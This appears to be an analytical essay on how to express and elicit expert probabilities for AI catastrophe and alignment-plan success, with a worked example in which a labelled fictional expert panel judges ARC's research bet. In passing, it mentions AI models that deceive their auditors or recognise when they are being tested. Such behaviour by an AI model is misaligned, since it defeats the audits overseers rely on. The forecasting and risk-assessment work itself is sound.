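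Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. For asteroids, scientists can use theory to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed to large ones that nobody has seen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have to guess. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

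Track records can't easily settle such disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better logarithmic score. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%, which is still far too many for a human panel.

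Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, like Gold's objection to figures for extinction, is weaker for the parts of an alignment plan that researchers can test, such as audits. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, and they don't object to companies using forecasts of extinction risk for their own decisions. So a company could use an estimate to choose between alignment plans without contradicting them. They object to a government using the estimate to restrict what other people may do.

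### Acting before the evidence is in

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs reasons that it can explain to the people who bear the costs. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it should be able to tell the companies that lose money why the risk is 10% and not 0.01%.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, grants much of this. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court that excludes hearsay. Both reject some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, because people are biased and need rules that everyone can check. She thinks loosening these standards in government would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation.

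But Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, and thinks such slow standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed". Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by her account a scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years. AI is changing too fast to wait that long. METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools from early 2025 and found that they seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When it tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid working without AI.

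Cotra still hopes researchers can agree on enough facts in time to support serious technical standards. She doesn't say how likely that is, and her example of the trial suggests it will be hard.

Officials often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities, because waiting for better evidence is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to support them either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One commenter objected that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. That seems right, since otherwise the lowest estimate in the range would determine the policy.

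Some policies may pass both tests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out where Kapoor's side agrees with forecasters who expect far faster change. Both sides support independent audits and transparency from developers. An overall probability of catastrophe matters little to a decision that people would make the same way at 1% and at 20%.

### What people do with a number

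Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the results of multiplying a guess by an enormous loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of such a calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

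The arithmetic is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is about 800,000 lives. But even a cut of 0.001 percentage points would save over 80,000 lives in expectation, so almost any guess would justify the institute. The calculation doesn't help anyone choose between this institute and another project whose supporters make a similar guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to worries about tiny probabilities that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny. That is true, but the reduction in risk from any one project may still be tiny.

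People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They suggest that experts state their fears in plain words instead of giving a probability.

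Words are worse than numbers, however. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* reports that when leading members of a US government science advisory board put numbers on terms proposed for cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000. The highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than 100,000, and the two terms overlapped. Two officials who agree that a plan is "likely" to work may never notice that they mean different things, whereas someone who misjudges what 15% implies can at least find out that others disagree about it.

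### Can experts predict what people will do?

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many expert elicitations on climate and energy. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he describes the method as a potentially valuable addition to other evidence. But like Colson and Cooke, he questions whether even knowledgeable people can predict outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. This doubt is a serious problem for an alignment plan that requires executives to delay a profitable release or two governments to keep an agreement.

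The pandemic provides some evidence on the other side. *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science* (2023) reports that when governments changed their policies, forecasts that drew partly on human judgement were more accurate than those that relied only on epidemiological assumptions. The experts may have been better at anticipating when restrictions would end and how people would respond. This shows that judgement can improve on a model that ignores politics, but not that it is good enough to forecast a ten-year treaty. The paper also warns against treating such forecasts as estimates of what a different policy would have caused, which is what people choosing between alignment plans need.

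An analyst can avoid part of the problem by specifying the company's behaviour in the question, as the organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation did when they fixed the path of warming. Alignment researchers could estimate the chance that a plan works if the company completes every audit, and someone else would have to estimate the chance that it completes them. If nobody can make that second estimate well, the analyst should publish only the conditional probability and clearly label it as conditional.

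### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer argues that its alignment plan has only a 0.1% risk of catastrophic failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of failure *if the argument is sound*. If *F* is failure and *A* is the argument being sound, then

P(*F*) = P(*F* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*F* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

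If reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 20% risk of failure if it is, the overall risk is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01095,

or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the developer's figure, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Refining the calculation until the claimed risk falls to 0.01% would lower the total only to 1.0%. Halving the chance of a flaw in the argument would lower it to 0.6%.

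A 5% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists have missed important flaws too. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

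The safety argument for a particle collider in New York put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion. A flawed safety argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, so the formula must include the 20% as well as the 5%.

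The hardest number to justify is the 20% risk assumed if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. But even a rough value limits what a developer can credibly claim. At 20%, a developer who claims an overall risk of 0.1% must also show that the chance of a flaw in the argument is below 0.5%.

A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being unsound, and either one, if sound, would keep the risk at 0.1%. Both fail with probability 0.25%, which brings the overall risk down to 0.15%. But if the second argument fails half the time when the first does, perhaps because both assume that the model can't recognise a test, the overall risk is 0.6%.

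This correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. With the same 5% and 20%, a calculated risk of 7% would rise only to 7.7%, and one of 75% would fall to about 72%. The correction also applies to figures that come from a particular argument or model, whereas Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A is a personal judgment that may already allow for his being wrong. If it does, correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

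### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks a probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to explain the difference. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. What is the chance of rolling a star?

You know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to degree 1/6. This is the *belief* in a star. Two sides are blank, so at most four of the six could have a star. That 4/6 is the *plausibility* of a star, which is one minus the belief that a star won't come up. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

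An expert could divide 100% between evidence that an alignment plan will succeed, evidence that it will fail, and ignorance. Suppose she answers 20%, 10% and 70%. Her belief in success is 0.2 and its plausibility is 0.9. Another expert might answer 67%, 33% and 0%. Lohn calculates probability by ignoring the unknown part and dividing the support for an outcome by the total support for either outcome, which gives both experts about 67%. The second expert has finished looking at the evidence and the first has hardly started, so a board that saw only the 67% might approve a plan it should have studied for another year.

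Lohn's formula is only one way to get a probability. If the first expert instead split her ignorance evenly between success and failure, she would say 55%. The formula also gives strange answers when all the evidence points one way. Someone with 15% support for catastrophe, none against it and 85% ignorance would have to call catastrophe certain.

It is also unclear how experts would arrive at the percentages. An expert who says she is missing 70% of the relevant information has to know how much there is in total, which is harder than counting the unseen sides of a die. Lohn accepts that this is an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" and that experts have had less practice at it than at giving probabilities.

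Combining experts' answers creates more difficulties. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe and shows how much depends on what the rest of their answers means:

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | How the analyst combines them | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
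| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

If the rest of each expert's weight is evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance.

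Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each had 15% support for catastrophe and were ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe would be 80%. That would be absurd if all ten had read the same three papers, as alignment researchers often have. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging in such cases, and acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give different results.

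His practical suggestion is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. This doesn't depend on any of the rules above. The extra questions take little effort, and the answers would be useful even if experts gave them in words instead of numbers.

### Probability ranges

An expert can show ignorance more simply by giving the lowest and highest probabilities they think the evidence can support. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) accepts such bounds as well as single probabilities. For the die, the range would be 1/6 to 4/6, the same as belief and plausibility. The two methods can give different ranges when experts conflict. In Lohn's example, the two experts' probabilities range from 15% to 20%, but Yager's rule gives 3%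 to 32%.

Unlike credible ranges, probability ranges are hard to check against outcomes. If an expert gives a plan a 10% to 60% chance of success, neither success nor failure shows that the range was wrong. Experts could avoid ever being shown wrong by always answering 0% to 100%.

Ranges are most useful when a decision has a threshold. Suppose a board will approve a plan only if the risk of catastrophic failure is below 1%. It could approve a plan with a range of 0.1% to 0.5% and reject one with a range of 2% to 20%. In the earlier calculation, suppose the reviewers can only put the chance of a flawed argument between 1% and 10%, and the risk of failure if it is flawed between 5% and 50%. The overall risk is then between about 0.15% and 5.1%, so the board can't yet decide. If further review showed that the chance of a flaw was at most 1%, the overall risk would be at most 0.6%, and the board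 could approve the plan without narrowing the 5% to 50% range.

Advocates of structured elicitation would object to stopping at a range. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, call "deep uncertainty" a fig leaf for unstructured guesswork. They argue that a subjective probability isn't an unknown fact about the world, so nobody can decline to give one by saying they don't know it. However, *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* notes that, according to basic work in decision theory, a person's knowledge need not fit a single set of probabilities. In a well-known example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing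 red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences.

An expert can always name a number if pressed, and a board that has to vote may need one. But the board shouldn't assume that the expert would bet on that number as readily as on a coin toss. The analyst can ask for both a single probability and a range, and score experts only on the single probabilities.

### Choosing a format

| Format | What a decision maker can do with it | What it can hide |
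|---|---|---|
| Single probability | Weigh costs against benefits, and check forecasts against outcomes over many questions | How much evidence supports it |
| Probability range | See whether the decision would change within the range | Which values in the range are more likely |
| Belief and plausibility | Tell a lack of evidence from evidence on both sides, and decide where to investigate | How likely the outcome is, and how much depends on the rule for combining experts |
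| Each expert's own probability | See whether the panel has split into camps | Mistakes that all the experts share |

Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's answers without pooling them, because a pooled distribution may represent nobody's view. He also warns against using pooled answers in further calculations where effects don't simply add up. Suppose a plan has two steps, and an optimist gives each a 90% chance while a pessimist gives each 10%. Their probabilities for the whole plan are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers for each step first would give 50% per step and 25% for the whole plan.

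Even an accurate number in the right format may not help much with planning. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would have misled them. Similarly, a 10% risk that an alignment plan fails could come mostly from models that deceive their auditors or from executives who skip the audits. Deception calls for better audits, but skipped audits call for someone outside the company who can stop a release.

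## How would the procedure run for one real alignment plan?

Suppose that in early 2027 a funder is deciding whether to renew its support for ARC. ARC's riskier bet is that finding explanations for a neural network's behaviour is tractable, and the funder wants to know how likely that is to be true. Christiano puts the probability below 50%. ARC and its research are real, but the funder's request, the panel, the test results and every answer below are fictional.

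### Three versions of the question

The analyst could start from the earlier question of whether a program will beat test runs using the same compute at predicting a language model's success rates on at least 15 of 20 kinds of mathematics problem. That question is clear, but it tests the bet poorly. If a model solves half the problems of some kind, 10,000 test runs will usually give its success rate to within one percentage point, which is very hard to beat. ARC most wants explanations for questions that test runs can't feasibly answer, so its method could work on those questions and still fail this test.

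Version 2 is therefore about rare errors. It uses easy problems that the model gets wrong between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 attempts. At the lowest error rate, 10,000 runs have a 90% chance of showing no errors. The analyst can still find the true rates by running a small model 10 million times on each kind of problem.

The scoring also has to change. Under a squared penalty, a program that always answered "zero" would on average score better than an estimate from 10,000 test runs on any error rarer than one in 10,000. Version 2 instead requires the program to come within a factor of two of the true rate on at least 15 of the 20 kinds. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, estimates from test runs would meet this standard on about nine kinds, and always guessing one in 10,000 would meet it on about six.

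Version 3 closes another gap. Statisticians can estimate rare events from cleverly chosen test runs, which might succeed without explaining anything. The final question is:

> By 31 December 2028, will anyone publish a program that estimates, without running a given language model, how often it fails on each of 20 kinds of easy mathematics problem, and comes within a factor of two of the true rate on at least 15?

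Under the question's notes, a neutral team picks the model, then picks the problems once the program is public. The notes also limit the program's computation to the equivalent of 10,000 runs for each kind of problem. Programs written by AI count, because the bet is about whether the search is feasible, whoever does it.

Settling definitions can take longer than any other step. *Using the Classical Model for Source Attribution of Pathogen-Caused Illnesses* (Beshearse, Nane and Havelaar, 2021) describes a US study of how people catch 33 pathogens. In one example, a man feeds his chickens, washes his hands, rinses lettuce in the same sink and gets salmonella from the lettuce, so the source could be classed as either an animal or food. The team needed several months to settle its definitions, then gave the experts a quiz of 20 awkward scenarios to check that they all understood the definitions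 the same way.

The analyst could quiz the ARC panel on whether a program passes if it runs a smaller copy of the model, or if its authors finish it in December 2028 but publish it in January 2029. The analyst can't foresee every such case. In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) advise removing ambiguities until the remaining ones aren't worth the effort.

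### Who does what

*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) lists the people an elicitation needs besides the experts who answer the questions. A decision maker needs the estimate, an analyst designs the study, and a facilitator runs the discussion. At least one specialist helps with the questions but doesn't answer them. One person can do several of these jobs, but the analyst and facilitator should preferably have no stake in the outcome.

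The funder is the decision maker here. If it has supported ARC before, as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has, it isn't neutral, because a low estimate would reflect badly on its earlier grant. It should therefore let the analyst choose the judges.

ARC's researchers present their case and leave, and the analyst publishes their probabilities separately. The analyst also has to check who else counts as an insider. For example, Ryan Greenblatt's forecasting record makes him an obvious candidate for the panel, but he works at Redwood Research. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood, and ARC lists him as one of its three board members. That needn't exclude Greenblatt, but readers should know about it.

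Christiano also has to declare his appointments to the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, as well as his role advising a US government centre that evaluates AI models. It is hard to say which way these roles would bias him, since ARC's work matters most if the methods that companies like OpenAI now use break down.

Hanea and colleagues report that panels of five to 12 experts are usually enough. With fewer than five, one outlier can move the average a long way, and beyond 12 each extra person adds little. The fictional panel has five judges to keep the arithmetic short, but a real one should start with at least eight in case some drop out. In the pathogen study, the organisers identified 182 candidates, of whom 58 applied and 48 took part.

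The five judges are:

- A, a former collaborator of ARC
- B, a theoretical computer scientist
- C, who works on a rival approach to explaining neural networks at an AI company
- D, a machine learning researcher who has criticised ARC's approach
- E, a forecaster with a good record on AI questions

### The evidence file and the test

The judges all need the same evidence. Beshearse and colleagues gave their experts a 122-page file with a standard table for each pathogen, and told them it wasn't exhaustive. Thirty pages might be enough for a single question about ARC. The file should set out the plan, the best arguments for and against it, and ARC's unpublished attempts, especially the failures.

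*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains one of ARC's most relevant published results. It estimated the average error of simple, very wide networks without running them on examples, much more efficiently than by sampling. But the networks had random weights and no training, so they had no learned behaviour to explain. The judges have to decide how far this success would carry over to a trained language model.

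For the test, a neutral team applies ARC's method to networks of new sizes, and to some networks after a little training. The judges see the result for an untrained network and estimate how much the method's error grows. The analyst writes 15 such seed questions, varying the type of network and task so that the answers don't all depend on one fact. Experiments on small networks can finish in days, whereas Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found it hard to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would have answers within three to six months.

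The seed questions should be about quantities that vary smoothly, such as the ratio of two errors. Small counts cause trouble. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower whole number she can give as her 5% value is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Error ratios could differ by factors of thousands, so the analyst should decide before the test whether to measure information on a logarithmic scale.

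People outside the panel should try the whole procedure before the judges see any of it. Beshearse and colleagues used six testers. Two might be enough for ARC, and they might well notice that a program could win by always answering "zero".

On the first morning of the workshop, the judges practise on a few questions and then answer the seeds. The analyst locks their answers that day. In the pathogen study, experts could consult sources for the target questions but not for the seeds. The ARC judges use the evidence file for both, so that the test resembles the real task. The file therefore can't contain any seed answers.

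### Estimates before and after discussion

Each judge then privately writes down a best estimate of the probability, a lower and an upper bound, their reasons, and what would change their mind. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for bounds, even though the meaning of bounds is unclear for an event that can happen only once. Thinking about how the probability could be higher or lower may improve the best estimate, though they say few studies have tested this. They would use only the best estimate in calculations.

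The facilitator shows everyone the answers and reasons without names. The judges discuss them and then privately answer again. These are the fictional results:

| Judge | First estimate | Final estimate | Final bounds | Weight from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0 |
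| E | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.35 |

A thinks success on random networks is a strong start, but lowers their probability after C argues that training creates structure that makes the problem much harder. D had assumed people must be able to read the explanations. The question doesn't require this, so D raises their probability slightly. E also raises theirs after B describes how much of the programming AI agents could do. B expects the method to work on small trained networks but perhaps not on a language model by 2028.

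The discussion corrected D's misreading, but the judges still disagree about what training does to a network, and their final answers differ by a factor of nine.

### Three pooled numbers

With equal weights, the panel's probability is

(0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.23.

With the weights from the seed questions, it is

0.05 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.19.

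C has half of the weight and also works on a rival approach, so the analyst checks what happens without C. The other weights add up to 0.50, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives

(0.0225 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.0875) / 0.50 = 0.28.

Leaving out any other judge gives a probability between 0.16 and 0.19, so the weighted result depends far more on C than on anyone else. Rescaling is a shortcut. Information scores depend partly on the whole group's answers, so a full check would recalculate them without C.

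Publishing only one of these numbers would mislead people. Suppose the funder will renew its grant only if the probability is above 0.20. It would renew at 0.23 or 0.28 but refuse at 0.19, so supporters and critics of ARC could each quote a correctly calculated number. Someone who sees all three can tell that the panel's answers don't settle this decision. If the threshold were 0.15, all three numbers would support renewal, and the choice of weights wouldn't affect the decision.

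The pooled numbers also hide how much the judges disagree. The individual answers run from 0.05 to 0.45, while the pooled numbers run only from 0.19 to 0.28. A funder who finds C's argument about training convincing may reasonably end up near 0.10.

If the analyst drops only D, who did worst on the seeds, and weights the other four equally, the estimate is 0.275. The same test scores can therefore lower or raise the estimate from 0.23, depending on how the analyst uses them. The analyst should choose how to calculate the main figure before seeing any answers. For this panel I would weight all five members equally, because weights based on the test scores depend on a doubtful assumption.

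The funder also shouldn't put 0.23 straight into the earlier calculation of ARC's overall chance of success. That calculation included finishing in time as a separate condition, but the panel's question already has a deadline. Multiplying 0.23 by the probability of finishing in time would count the risk of being late twice.

### Ranges for the test, a probability for the target

The judges' weights are based on how well they gave ranges for quantities, but the target question is about the probability of an event. Using the weights here assumes that skill at the first task carries over to the second. C might be excellent at predicting experiments on small networks but no better than A at predicting a research breakthrough.

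Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared how well experts gave ranges for single quantities with how well they judged the dependence between quantities. Experts who were better at one task tended to be worse at the other. This is a reason not to take the ARC weights for granted, though it doesn't show that they are wrong, because neither task involved judging an event.

The analyst could avoid the mismatch by turning the target into a quantity. For each kind of problem, the program's estimate is off by some factor. If the analyst ranks the 20 factors from smallest to largest, the program passes when the 15th is no more than two. A judge could give a range for that 15th factor in the best program published by the deadline. Suppose her 5% value is 1.6 and her median is 4. Spreading the probability evenly between them gives a chance of success of

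0.05 + 0.45 × (2 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6) = 0.125.

Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives 0.16 instead, so the analyst would have to choose the method beforehand. Judges might also find this question harder than the original. It would be sensible to ask both and check whether each judge's two answers roughly agree.

### What an auditor needs

An outsider should be able to reproduce all three pooled numbers and see where each input came from:

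| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | All three versions, with dates and reasons for changes, and the quiz | Whether anyone changed the question after seeing estimates |
| Seeds | The 15 questions, their true answers and sources | Whether the test was relevant and fair |
| Estimates | Each judge's seed answers, first and final probabilities, and bounds, under a code | Whether the pooling is right and whom the discussion moved |
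| Rationales | Each judge's reasons, in wording they have approved | Whether the judges answered the same question |
| Interests | Jobs, funding, shares, and ties to ARC or its rivals, for judges, analyst and funder | Whether the result depends on people with a particular interest |
| Code | The calculations, software version and pooling rule, dated before the workshop | Whether the published numbers can be reproduced |
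| Revisions | Dates and events that will trigger a new estimate | Whether the panel ignored inconvenient news |

In the pathogen study, each expert had a random number, and only the elicitation team could link numbers to names. With only five judges, "former collaborator of ARC" might identify judge A, so the public file should list the judges' interests separately from their codes. The independent reviewer who holds the key can rerun the calculation, leaving out any judge who has a particular tie.

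Written reasons are often more useful than the scores. In the joint European and American study of nuclear accidents behind Cooke and Goossens' guide, every expert explained in writing how they reached their answers, and the reports included these explanations. Hemming and colleagues also published their data and code. They found the classical model's usual software hard to use, and it made their analysis difficult to reproduce. For five judges, an analyst could write a short script instead.

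The conditions for revising the estimate need dates too. Christiano thought in 2026 that a failure might show within 6 to 12 months, so some of the evidence should arrive during 2027. The panel could agree to meet again on 31 December 2027 and ask whether anyone has estimated rare errors in any trained language model without running it. Suppose the judges think there is a 70% chance that this will have happened by then if the final answer is yes, and a 20% chance if it is no. The estimate should then rise from 0.23 to about 0.51 if it has happened, and fall to about 0.10 if it hasn't.

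The panel should also meet early if ARC abandons this approach or if AI advances so fast that the 2028 deadline no longer makes sense. The old estimates stay in the record so that people can check any later claims about what the panelists expected.

### Cost, time and what to cut

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that a formal elicitation can easily take months or years. Beshearse and colleagues needed about 14 months to prepare a two-day workshop, though theirs was a large exercise with 48 experts and 47 target questions. If preparation took that long here, ARC might already know whether its bet had failed by the time the panel met.

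A single question should take much less time, perhaps four to six months. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that experts can reasonably answer 20 questions in a day, which leaves room for 15 seeds and the target. This is a rough estimate of the work:

| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Question, quiz and evidence file | 40 |
| Seed questions and experiments | 35 |
| Dry run and corrections | 10 |
| Recruiting judges and checking interests | 10 |
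| Judges' time, four days each | 20 |
| Running the two-day workshop | 6 |
| Analysis, review and publication | 20 |
| **Total** | **141** |

At $1,000 a day, this comes to about $140,000, plus travel and computing. Researchers at AI companies may cost far more, and their employers may not release them. The expense makes sense for a grant of several million dollars, but only if the estimate could change the decision.

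The seed questions are the most obvious thing to cut, since they take a quarter of the work and the main figure doesn't use the weights. Their benefit may also be modest. Hemming and colleagues compared equal weighting with performance weighting in eight groups of reef experts. The median product of calibration and information was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two best versions of performance weighting. As with other panels, the gain came from narrower ranges, and they scored the pools on the same questions that had set the weights. They warn that an improvement isn't guaranteed, and consider equal weighting a good fallback for people who lack the resources for the test.

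But without seeds, the funder would have no evidence about whether these five people judge uncertainty well. I would drop the seeds for a small grant but keep them for a first panel on ARC, partly because later panels could reuse the method and compare results.

Meeting by video would save travel and some of the judges' time, but it may make their answers worse. Colson and Cooke note that experts in a large set of remote panels for the World Health Organization did worse than those in the mostly in-person studies they reviewed, possibly because the panels were remote. If the judges do meet by video, a facilitator should at least watch them answer the seed questions.

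Dropping the seeds, halving the work on the question and evidence file, and asking each judge for two days instead of four would reduce the total to about 76 person-days. The second of these cuts should come from the evidence file, not from the wording of the question. The private first estimates, written reasons and declarations of interest should stay, because they take very little time and an auditor can't reconstruct them afterwards.
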